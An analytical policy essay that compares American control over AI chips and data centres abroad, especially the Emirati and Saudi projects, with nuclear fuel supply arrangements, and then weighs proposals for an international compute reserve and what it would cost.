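US control over chips extends further than nuclear suppliers' control over fuel. Suppliers restrict enrichment, reprocessing and the transfer of fuel to other countries, because those steps could lead to a bomb. None of the fuel agreements described earlier lets the supplier decide who may buy the reactor's electricity. The November rule lets the United States decide who may rent computing power. One reason for the difference is that a customer that rents enough computing power can leave with a trained model.

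Fuel customers also agree to their restrictions and receive something in return. The Emirates, for example, obtained an American promise to try to maintain their fuel supply. Malaysia and Indonesia are not parties to the November rule and received no promise of supply. Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower status in the American export system. The Commerce Secretary can also expand the rule without their consent by adding countries to the list of five after consulting another senior official.

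A closer precedent is the 1978 American law that changed the terms of Tarapur's fuel supply after India had built the station. Data-centre operators who bought chips relying on BIS's old advice can also complain that the terms changed afterwards. They have less legal protection than India had, because an advisory opinion is not a treaty or a supply contract. But they are less vulnerable to an immediate cut-off, because they can keep using installed chips for years, while Tarapur needed regular fuel deliveries. Operators suffer mainly when they want to expand or replace their chips.

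Compliance is also harder to verify. IAEA inspectors can seal a fuel assembly and check three months later that it is still in place. Counting the chips in a Malaysian data centre doesn't show whether the operator has kept to the limit, because a chip can serve a different customer every hour without being moved. Washington has to rely on the operator's customer records, which it can demand only indirectly through the companies that sell the chips.

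A host state could reduce its dependence by finding a second supplier, as the Emirates did for their fuel. Huawei is the obvious alternative for AI chips, but in May 2025 BIS warned that using its Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American export rules. A Malaysian operator that turned to Huawei to escape American conditions could therefore break American law by doing so.

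## American-run data centres in the Gulf

Unlike Malaysia and Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates negotiated the American rules for the chips on its territory. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the Emirates announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would draw up to 5 gigawatts of power, with American companies running much of the computing. It is the largest planned case of supplier-operated compute abroad. Saudi Arabia has relied more on HUMAIN, a state-owned AI company launched the same month, which buys American chips and runs many of them itself.

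### Who owns the chips and who runs them

The campus begins with a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. The Emirati AI company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to the partners' announcement in Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

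Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for a Georgetown University research centre, compared the four main Gulf projects:

| Project | Who runs the buildings | Who runs the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, Emirates | G42 | Microsoft |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies |
| Amazon and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud, and HUMAIN runs its own language models on it |
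| Nvidia and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN | HUMAIN |

Ownership of the chips is harder to establish. G42 reportedly owns and pays for Stargate UAE, so it may also own the chips that OpenAI and Oracle run there. Under a preliminary agreement, the Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year. About 100,000 would go to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The 20% share limits what G42 receives, but Emirati customers could use more by renting chips from the American companies.

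HUMAIN buys many of its own chips. It has borrowed from a Saudi infrastructure fund to pay for them, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Since 1 November 2026, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund has owned 51% of HUMAIN and the oil company Saudi Aramco has owned 49%. The main American-run part of HUMAIN's plans is a site in Riyadh where Amazon would install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*.

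### Licences with unpublished conditions

The best-documented security terms apply to the smallest arrangement in the Emirates. In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a facility that Microsoft runs inside a G42 data centre. Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42 that April, and the two companies had signed a binding agreement with input from both governments. Its text is secret, but Chavez pieced together the main terms from public statements:

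- G42 checks its customers and excludes Chinese ones.
- A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter.
- Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts.

The agreement appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates. Stargate UAE had no equivalent when Chavez wrote in October 2025.

A month later the Commerce Department authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, probably 35,000 each. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish. Chavez had expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and staff, require records that auditors could check, and give the United States a right of inspection. These terms would resemble nuclear safeguards, except that the supplier rather than an international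 agency would carry out the inspections. The actual terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether G42 and HUMAIN received the same ones. The Emirates' promise not to enrich uranium, by contrast, is public.

In July 2026 BIS went much further for the Emirates. Under its rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), three groups can receive advanced chips without a licence:

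- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42.

According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, the recipient and every end user must be on the approved list, but purchasers and intermediaries need not be. The rule does not specify whether a company that rents computing time counts as an end user. It also sets no limit on the number of chips and does not mention the 2025 reporting requirements, so it is unclear whether those apply to later deliveries.

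Under the permission for government agencies, the Emirati armed forces can now buy advanced chips and operate them without any American company on site. This weakens the case for calling the whole arrangement American-run.

G42 and Core42 have a less secure position than the American companies because their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. By then they must become "U.S. companies", a term BIS left undefined, or apply again. No nuclear supplier asked the Emirates to make their power company foreign. If G42 and Core42 did become American, Washington could claim authority over them as its own companies as well as through their chips.

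Operators approved under the July rule must still follow American controls on how chips are used. Under the November 2026 rule on Chinese rentals, for example, an approved operator in Abu Dhabi still needs a licence to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company. The July rule does not cover Saudi Arabia, where Chavez expected future chip exports to require individual licences.

### How much was running by late 2026

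Very little of the Emirati campus was ready. The ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said in May that the first chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would be running "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In late October those 200 megawatts were not yet running but were due by the end of the year, according to an opinion article, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Everything beyond the first gigawatt was only planned.

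The 35,000 chips licensed in November 2025 would not have used all of the first 200 megawatts of capacity. A server with 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 chips need about 68 megawatts. The reported maximum of 500,000 chips a year would need almost a gigawatt, so filling the full campus would take five years of imports at that maximum.

By the end of August, HUMAIN was already serving customers with chips from the American company AMD, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026). Days later, TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* described an Nvidia-based cloud that Saudi government bodies and businesses were using. Neither article gives the capacity of these systems.

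HUMAIN planned to begin installing 14 megawatts of Nvidia systems, about 6,000 chips, in the last quarter of 2026 and another 70 megawatts from mid-2027, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The combined 84 megawatts is less than 3% of the 3 gigawatts HUMAIN wants by 2030. An unnamed American client is to use 50 of the 84 megawatts, although the companies have not completed the agreements for 2027.

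### What Washington could do after a breakdown

If the United States and the Emirates fell out after the first 200 megawatts had started running, Washington could stop exports of new chips almost at once. Export rules are exempt from the usual public consultation, and the July rule took effect four days before its official publication, so BIS could withdraw approvals just as quickly. It could also let G42's approval expire.

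Chips already installed would keep running under an embargo, but their owner would fall behind competitors as newer chips came out and would eventually run short of spare parts. India's Tarapur reactors likewise kept running, at reduced output, after the American embargo on parts.

American companies could also withdraw their engineers and stop maintaining the software. The effect would depend on how much of the work Emiratis already did, and Chavez found those operating details unsettled in late 2025. G42 would know the power and cooling systems because its data-centre company, Khazna, is building the site. Replacing the software that divides work among tens of thousands of chips would take time. But G42 should have engineers with the right experience, because its reported share of the chip imports is meant for clusters it operates itself.

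Suspending accounts would have the quickest effect. In November 2026 the Emirati state oil company, ADNOC, agreed to use OpenAI's models to plan production, analyse oil fields and organise transport, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI closed that account, ADNOC would lose the service the same day. Oil would still flow, because ADNOC's experts keep control of the important decisions, but the company would have to return to slower methods.

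The Emirates could retaliate, because G42 controls the buildings and could cut the power to the American companies' machines. The companies' customers in other countries would then lose service too. Otaiba has said that the campus could serve roughly half the world's population, and the more foreign customers it has, the more damage the Emirates could do by closing it. Russia doesn't face this risk at Bushehr, because it doesn't use the plant's electricity.

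The comparison with fuel in a reactor that the supplier helps to run comes out differently at each step:

| After a breakdown | Reactor on foreign fuel | American-run data centre |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier stops deliveries | The plant closes when the loaded fuel and any stock run out | Installed chips keep working but become outdated |
| The supplier withdraws its staff | The operator may have to shut the reactor for safety | Service fails or deteriorates until local engineers take over |
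| The supplier suspends service remotely | Not possible | Immediate for cloud accounts and hosted models |
| The host seizes what is there | It gains plutonium but needs a reprocessing plant to extract it | It gains chips that can run other software |
| Inspectors return later | They can count the fuel | They can count the chips but not tell what the host did with them |

A supplier of compute therefore has a weaker hold than a fuel supplier over the equipment it leaves behind.

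### What a host could do with the chips

The seized chips would be a serious loss for the United States. Suppose the Emirates took 35,000 GB300s and each was only as fast as the older B200, which performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In a year, at 40% of full speed, they could perform:

35,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁷ operations

This is about a hundred times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The Emirates would still need researchers and data to make good use of the machines, but they would not need American permission. Chips that shut down without a regular signal from their maker would prevent use without permission, but the July rule does not require them.

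It also does not give the United States a right to demand the chips back, whereas the Emirates' nuclear agreement includes such a right for American-supplied material. The missing clause matters less than it seems, because a government prepared to seize a data centre would probably ignore a request to return the chips.

Washington's strongest means of deterring a seizure lie outside the data centre. BIS values Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, much of which Washington could freeze, and the Emirates rely on American forces for protection. These ties make a seizure unlikely while the alliance lasts. A host with little money in America and no need for American protection would lose less by seizing the chips, so the Emirati case is a poor guide to placing them in such a country.

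### When the supplier also runs the model

OpenAI for Countries, a programme announced in 2025, adds another layer of control. OpenAI works with governments and local investors to build data centres abroad and initially wanted ten projects, with the Emirates as its first partner, according to Capacity's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*. Chavez expects OpenAI and other American companies to supply and operate the models in Abu Dhabi as well as the cloud software. Emirati ministries, hospitals and schools would send questions to the models and receive answers.

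This is much safer for the supplier than renting out chips for training, because the customer has no model weights to take away. OpenAI does not release the weights of its leading models and presumably would not do so here either.

Machines in Abu Dhabi need the model's weights to run it. OpenAI could encrypt the weights and hold the keys in the United States, so that a seized server would contain an unreadable file. For its arrangement with G42, Microsoft has considered keeping chips and weights in a physically and logically separate "vault-within-a-vault". Encryption would protect the weights much as spent fuel protects the plutonium inside it, because the host would have the material but still need a difficult extra step to use it. The protection is less certain, however, because a single mistake in handling the keys could expose the model at once, whereas a reprocessing plant to extract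 plutonium takes years to build.

In exchange for this security, the customer becomes more dependent on the provider. A government that rents chips can run any model, including a free one whose weights it has downloaded, whereas a government that relies on OpenAI's service loses both the model and the machines if OpenAI leaves. Such a government can reduce the damage by keeping some chips of its own and testing a replacement model in advance, much as a careful utility qualifies a second maker of fuel assemblies.

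### The dispute over building in the Gulf

American officials have presented Stargate UAE as a way to place Gulf computing under American rather than Chinese influence. The Straits Times reported that the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for chips. G42 had already removed equipment from China's Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms. BIS also justified the July rule by citing the Emirates' help in the war against Iran, which suggests that the rule was partly a reward to an ally.

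Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the United States can stay ahead of China only by adding computing capacity abroad. He also thinks Gulf sites would let American companies serve Asia and Africa under American security rules. His argument is strongest if power is scarcer than chips. In the United States, new AI campuses can wait years for a grid connection, whereas Emirati state companies plan power stations and data centres together. If chips are scarcer, building in Abu Dhabi diverts chips from America without increasing total computing capacity.

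Even with its advantages, the Emirates would struggle to power the whole campus. At full load, the 5-gigawatt campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, equal to a quarter of the electricity the country consumed in 2025.

Opponents in Washington fear that Chinese companies could obtain the chips or rent them through the cloud, according to Silicon UK. Having American companies run the data centres is a reasonable answer to that concern, since Microsoft or Oracle can check their customers and would face penalties at home for breaking the rules. It does much less to answer the objection that the United States is moving advanced computing capacity to monarchies whose interests differ from its own, because an American operator can't guarantee how the Emirati government will behave in ten years. Chavez warns that without proper oversight the projects could become American in name only.

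Huawei cannot yet meet Chinese demand, so it could hardly supply Abu Dhabi with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips a year. The claim that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not is therefore unconvincing at this scale. Huawei may be able to supply that many later, which gives Washington a reason to secure customers now, but Washington also has time to insist on better conditions.

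The Carnegie Endowment divides the American options into control, diffusion and leverage. The Gulf agreements combine all three, although they conflict. Licence-free sales spread American technology faster, but Washington loses the regular decisions at which it could demand something in return. G42's nine-month approval preserves some of that leverage, while the open-ended permission for Emirati government agencies preserves much less.

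Gulf governments want control of their own, but they describe that aim differently. Otaiba said in May that the Emirates were "all in on American tech" and were not hedging, while HUMAIN, AMD and Cisco presented their Saudi systems as a way to rely less on other nations. HUMAIN buys chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. This resembles the Emirates' strategy of buying nuclear fuel from several companies, but it offers less protection. The fuel suppliers answered to different governments, whereas all three chip companies are American, so the US government could stop them all with one decision. HUMAIN also has an agreement with the French AI company Mistral, which can offer it an alternative model but does not supply chips.

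### Data centres as targets

Soon after the war began in February 2026, Iran started firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site.

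There is no sign that the strikes hit Stargate UAE itself. An executive at a state AI company said that work there "never stopped" and that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The schedule seems to have slipped slightly, though it is unclear whether the war was responsible. In June a promotional article, Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), gave the third quarter as the completion date, but that quarter passed without an announced opening. The original plan gave only 2026 as the start date for the first 200 megawatts.

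The war has affected the later phases more. Reuters' sources said in September that the Emirates would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences, and backup power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the project's details.

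Spreading out the chips makes it harder to destroy them all in one attack, but each site needs its own grid connection and cooling. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so the network would suit running models better than training them. American control would also cost more, because the operators would have to staff and secure every site, including some inside Emirati military facilities if the mountain plan goes ahead.

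Saudi Arabia is also exposed. On 10 October a Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport killed at least 13 people, and the kingdom postponed its main investment conference. HUMAIN still announced its larger Nvidia order twelve days later. The same week, the cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at a planned Saudi campus, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Customers have evidently not abandoned the region, though the preliminary agreement commits Nebius to little.

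A supplier that builds data centres in the Gulf exposes its chips to attack by the host's enemies, a danger it would avoid by renting out chips kept at home. American involvement probably increases the risk, since Iran has singled out technology sites with American links, and Stargate UAE is near the American forces at Al Dhafra Air Base, which has been attacked. An attacker also has less reason to spare a data centre than a reactor like Bushehr, because destroying a data centre releases no radioactive material.

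## Guaranteed compute for states without their own

The Gulf states obtained American chips partly because they could offer money, electricity and an alliance. Most countries have less to offer and will have to rent computing power from abroad, on terms that a foreign company or government can change. Several writers and the United Nations have proposed ways to make this access more dependable. None of their plans includes an equivalent of the IAEA's uranium fuel bank, a reserve that a country can draw on if its supply is cut off.

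### Cut-offs that customers remember

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity and 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in new sanctions against Russia, and within ten days Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Nayara told a Delhi court that its employees could not reach the email and data they needed for daily work, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

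Nayara accused Microsoft of breaching their contract based on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. The court issued notice on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Microsoft confirmed this and said it was talking to the EU about keeping the service running. Rediff (2025) reported that the court closed the case but let Nayara return if the problem recurred. An American company had cut off an Indian customer over European sanctions, so good relations with the supplier's government do not always guarantee access.

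Accounts differ on what happened at the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss provider, according to JusticeInfo. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court (Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). In a statement to Danish media, Microsoft said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official".

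A Microsoft director later told a British parliamentary committee that the court itself had made the decision. The company then asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Everyone agrees that Khan lost his account, but it is still unclear who decided to close it.

Microsoft has also withdrawn services on its own initiative. In 2025 it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services it provided to Israel's defence ministry, after finding evidence that supported parts of a report in The Guardian. Microsoft said it had examined only its own business records, not the ministry's content.

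None of these cases cut off a whole country's computing power, and two of them mainly concerned email. They are weaker evidence than the Tarapur fuel cut-off, but they show how quickly a provider can act. A shortage can also reduce service without any political dispute. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tightened its customers' usage limits at busy hours because it had too few chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026).

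### What the proposals promise

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) models its proposal on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and stop outsiders from undercutting them. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency to set and monitor safety standards. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to states that meet those standards.

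*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that the United States and other democracies should build data centres and secure the chip supply chain together. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) describes the Global Fund for AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed.

| Proposal | Who supplies | Who qualifies | What the recipient gives up | What binds the supplier |
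|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The members that gain most from AI | Most states willing to accept the rules | Looser AI safety rules, and some trade with non-members | A duty to share benefits, with no amount set |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Chip companies, through ordinary sales | States that the agency finds compliant | Freedom from outside monitoring of large AI projects | Nothing obliges anyone to sell |
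| Democratic coalition | Companies in the United States and partner countries | Democracies, especially those with power, land or capital | Possibly the right to set their own security standards | Nothing, since it has no formal structure |
| UN Global Fund | Donors pay, and recipients could rent from cloud companies | Countries with the least AI capacity | Little, though grants may depend on results | Nothing, since contributions are voluntary |

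O'Keefe comes closest to promising computing power. Recipients could choose among several benefits, including cash, cheaper use of finished models and "dedicated inference capacity", meaning chips set aside for running models. He warns that a state might accept chips and model weights and then leave the agreement. Reserved capacity in a supplier's data centre avoids this risk, because a state that leaves has no chips or weights to take with it. But it also lets the other members cut off a recipient's access if they expel it for breaking the rules. O'Keefe wants recipients to help draft the terms, but does not say who would decide on an expulsion.

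Belfield's treaty would permit compliant states to buy chips, but a company could still charge any price or refuse to sell. A state that lost its access could regain it by returning to compliance. Belfield expects the threat of exclusion to work because chips become outdated within a few years, so a state can't stockpile them. That could also give a customer reason not to rely on the treaty. He acknowledges that critics may see an unfair division between permitted and excluded states, as they do in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The scheme needs active support only from the few allies that dominate chip production, so customers would have little say in it.

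Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that if a country relies on foreign computing power, "access might be throttled or cut" in a crisis. They propose that countries host data centres, which a government can inspect, tax and regulate even if a foreign company runs them. Coalition members might receive chips on preferential terms. But the coalition would be a loose network, so a member whose order was refused would have nowhere to appeal. A poor country with an unreliable grid would also have little to contribute, and so little influence.

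The UN fund is designed for such countries. It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help the least prepared states acquire a minimum of skills, data, models and computing power. The computing power would often come from a small local system supplemented by cloud services. Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on the fund's steering committee. One funding suggestion is that technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. The fund would help countries get started, but it could close once it had met its goals, so it could not guarantee service for decades.

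Progress has been slow. UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a $3 billion target for the fund at a summit in February 2026 (UN News, 2026), but by July he had not yet presented his recommendations for it (The Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). He has also mentioned computing credits and shared regional centres in a UN speech. In October the UN Development Programme and the GSMA, the mobile industry's association, agreed to improve access to computing power in Africa. Whitehead's *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (2026) names no provider and gives no amount.

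A different approach would limit the supplier's discretion. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) proposes agreements under which governments share technology by default and must justify withholding it. Countries could join at several levels, and those that accepted more transparency would receive more advanced technology. Such an agreement would give a customer grounds to challenge a refusal, but somebody would still need to hear the complaint.

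### A compute reserve on the fuel bank's rules

Suppose a group of states set up a reserve of 10,000 AI chips and copied the rules of the IAEA bank as closely as possible. The bank supplies uranium only in response to exceptional, non-commercial disruptions. The compute reserve would likewise help a state whose provider had suspended service over sanctions, export rules or a political dispute, but not a state that had lost service because it failed to pay.

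Under this rule, a shortage would not entitle members to draw on the reserve, although in 2026 customers were more likely to go without capacity because of a shortage than because of politics. Covering shortages would be impractical because every member would ask for help at once.

The reserve would have to act much faster than the fuel bank, because a cloud customer has no equivalent of the fuel already loaded in a reactor to keep it running. The reserve's manager might release 30 days of capacity within hours and investigate afterwards. A mistaken release would do little harm if the customer could only run existing models.

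That restriction would also make eligibility easier to decide. The IAEA bank relies on a state's safeguards record, and AI has no equivalent. An agency like Belfield's could eventually certify states, but until then the reserve could control what customers do with the chips. It would have good reason to forbid training, because 10,000 H100s could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year (by the method used earlier for the November 2026 rule), more than ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

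Limiting the reserve to states would exclude some customers with recent grievances. Nayara would need the Indian government to apply on its behalf, and the International Criminal Court could not apply at all.

As at the IAEA, one official could decide each case under criteria that the members had approved in advance. But American sanctions would still bind an American company running the chips, and American export rules apply to the chips even in other countries. The US government would have to exempt the reserve beforehand, wherever it was located. Congress could later withdraw the exemption, much as its 1978 law overrode the promise to supply Tarapur.

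Members would also have to prepare before any cut-off, by keeping recent copies of their data and programs at the reserve and practising moving their work there. Nayara's employees lost access to their data as well as their email, and reserve machines without copies of that data would not have restored it. Members that used a company's private model would need either the company's permission to run it on the reserve's chips or a substitute model they had already tested. Customers of the IAEA bank have a similar problem, because they must find a factory to make the bank's uranium into fuel.

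The bank's pricing rule is the hardest part to copy. Its customers pay to replace the uranium they take, which restores the stock. A compute customer could pay the market rate for the hours it used, but somebody would still have to pay for the hours when nobody needed the reserve.

### What it costs to keep chips waiting

Unlike uranium, which can stay in a cylinder for years, computing time cannot be stored. The reserve would therefore need idle chips or the right to displace other customers in an emergency.

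Reserving 10,000 chips for a year (8,760 hours) would take 87.6 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, a plausible rate for older chips such as the H100, this would cost $175 million to $263 million, more than the IAEA expected to spend on its fuel bank in ten years.

Newer chips cost much more to rent. The lowest on-demand price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues found for Nvidia's GB200 in May 2026 was $10.50 an hour, and they assume an average of $10. But the GB200 is also faster, and if each one only matches the B200, about 4,400 can replace 10,000 H100s.

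| Reserve | Price per chip-hour | Cost per year | Cost over ten years at constant prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | $2 | $175 million | $1.8 billion |
| 10,000 H100s | $3 | $263 million | $2.6 billion |
| 4,400 GB200s | $10 | $385 million | $3.9 billion |
| 10,000 GB200s | $10 | $876 million | $8.8 billion |
| IAEA fuel bank | – | $15 million on average | $150 million |

The reserve could negotiate a discount for a long contract or buy its own chips. Using the earlier illustrative figures of $30,000 per chip and $0.75 per chip per hour for everything else, owning 10,000 chips for four years would cost $563 million, or $141 million a year. Even if it owned its chips, the reserve would cost almost as much each year as the fuel bank was expected to cost in ten years. After four years the members would need to buy new chips, while the bank's uranium would still be usable.

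The 2026 chip shortage makes a reserve of idle chips harder to justify, because those chips would be unavailable to paying customers. Computing normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive, but CNAS found that the H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than several years earlier. Factories could not keep up with demand, and CNAS expected supply to remain tight until at least the end of the year.

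Reserving 4,400 GB200s for foreign governments would require only a small share of existing hardware, since a single OpenAI data centre in Texas was running an estimated 100,000 by December 2025. Finding the money would be harder. Congress approved $30 million to continue, through fiscal year 2026, the programme that gives American researchers access to computing power, and reserving the GB200s would cost nearly 13 times as much per year.

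A right to displace other users would be cheaper. A cloud company could rent out the reserved chips at a discount to customers who agreed to stop when an emergency began. If those customers paid half the normal price, the cost of the 4,400 chips would fall from $385 million to about $193 million a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data centre's chips are in use 70% of the time, so there might sometimes be enough idle chips to meet an emergency without displacing anyone.

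But spare hours may not be available when a customer needs them, and there are fewer of them during a shortage. The cloud company would also have to turn away paying customers to help a government that its own government might have recently sanctioned. A displacement right is therefore more like the British promise not to interrupt enrichment services than like a stock of uranium.

Members could share the cost, as with insurance. If forty states split an annual cost of $193 million, each would pay about $4.8 million. But insurance works best when few members claim at the same time, and one change in American export policy could cut many of them off from compute at once. The UN fund could pay instead, but even $3 billion would keep 4,400 fully reserved chips available for less than eight years and leave nothing for training people or collecting data.

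### What a customer can do for itself

For about the same money, a state could have a small system of its own. A rack of 72 GB200s costs $6.3 million a year at $10 per chip per hour, though buying one would also require a building, power and staff. Each chip has roughly 190 gigabytes of memory, so 11 can hold a model with a trillion weights, and the rest of the rack can serve more users.

The state could run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for others to download. The developer can stop releasing new versions but can't take back copies already downloaded. The UN report also favours adapting shared models, because building one from scratch is expensive.

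A local system would become less useful as its chips and model aged, and foreign companies would still control the replacements. Frazier notes that some countries already rely on China for open models. That dependence is milder than relying on a cloud account, because the customer keeps a working model if relations break down. For tax records, hospitals and other essential services, an older model that keeps working may be worth more than a better one that a provider can switch off.

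A second provider would help if one company chose to withdraw service, as Microsoft did with Israel's defence ministry. It would help less against American sanctions if both providers were American. Sabin (2026), in *UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants*, reports that a UN agency is working with Swiss-based DFINITY on AI services for governments. A non-American provider may still use American chips, but it would not have to close an account just because an American company had.

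Contracts offer some protection too. WorldECR (2025) reports that Nayara brought its claim under India's arbitration law. The timing suggests the case helped restore the service, though Microsoft may have had other reasons. Financial penalties in a contract would probably do little to keep a provider serving a customer under sanctions, because breaking sanctions can cost the provider far more than compensating that customer.

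A notice period would be more useful. If the provider had to continue service for 90 days and let the customer copy its data, the customer would have time to move its work elsewhere. Sanctions could override such a clause, so the supplier's government would have to allow time to wind down contracts.

For most small states, a modest local system, a second provider and a notice period would be a better use of money than a share in an international reserve. The reserve makes more sense for a state that depends on AI services too large for it to run alone.

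### Dependence with a guarantee

Frazier expects states to find any dependence on foreign AI supplies harder to accept as AI becomes more important to national power. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) raises the related objection that the UN's plans rely on large private investments to spread computing power, which could strengthen the same companies whose dominance worries the UN.

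A compute reserve would be open to both objections, because it would use the same companies' chips and probably their staff. The guarantee would cover interruptions of service, but it would not give the customer control over future prices, access to the next generation of chips or a say in how a foreign company designs its models. The guarantee might also lead governments to neglect the small systems that would protect them best.

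Full independence is hardly realistic, since a handful of countries dominate the production of advanced chips. But a state can still limit the damage any one supplier could do, and a guarantee helps with that if the state treats it as a supplement to its own system.

It is less clear what the supplier would gain. Governments paid for fuel assurances to discourage enrichment plants, which several customers could have built. Almost none of the countries that the UN fund would help could build an advanced chip factory, so their promise not to build one would be worth little to the United States. The United States might pay for a reserve to keep these countries from turning to China, and O'Keefe expects his own plan to compete with Chinese offers that impose fewer conditions. Every restriction on training or demand for inspection would then make the American offer less attractive.
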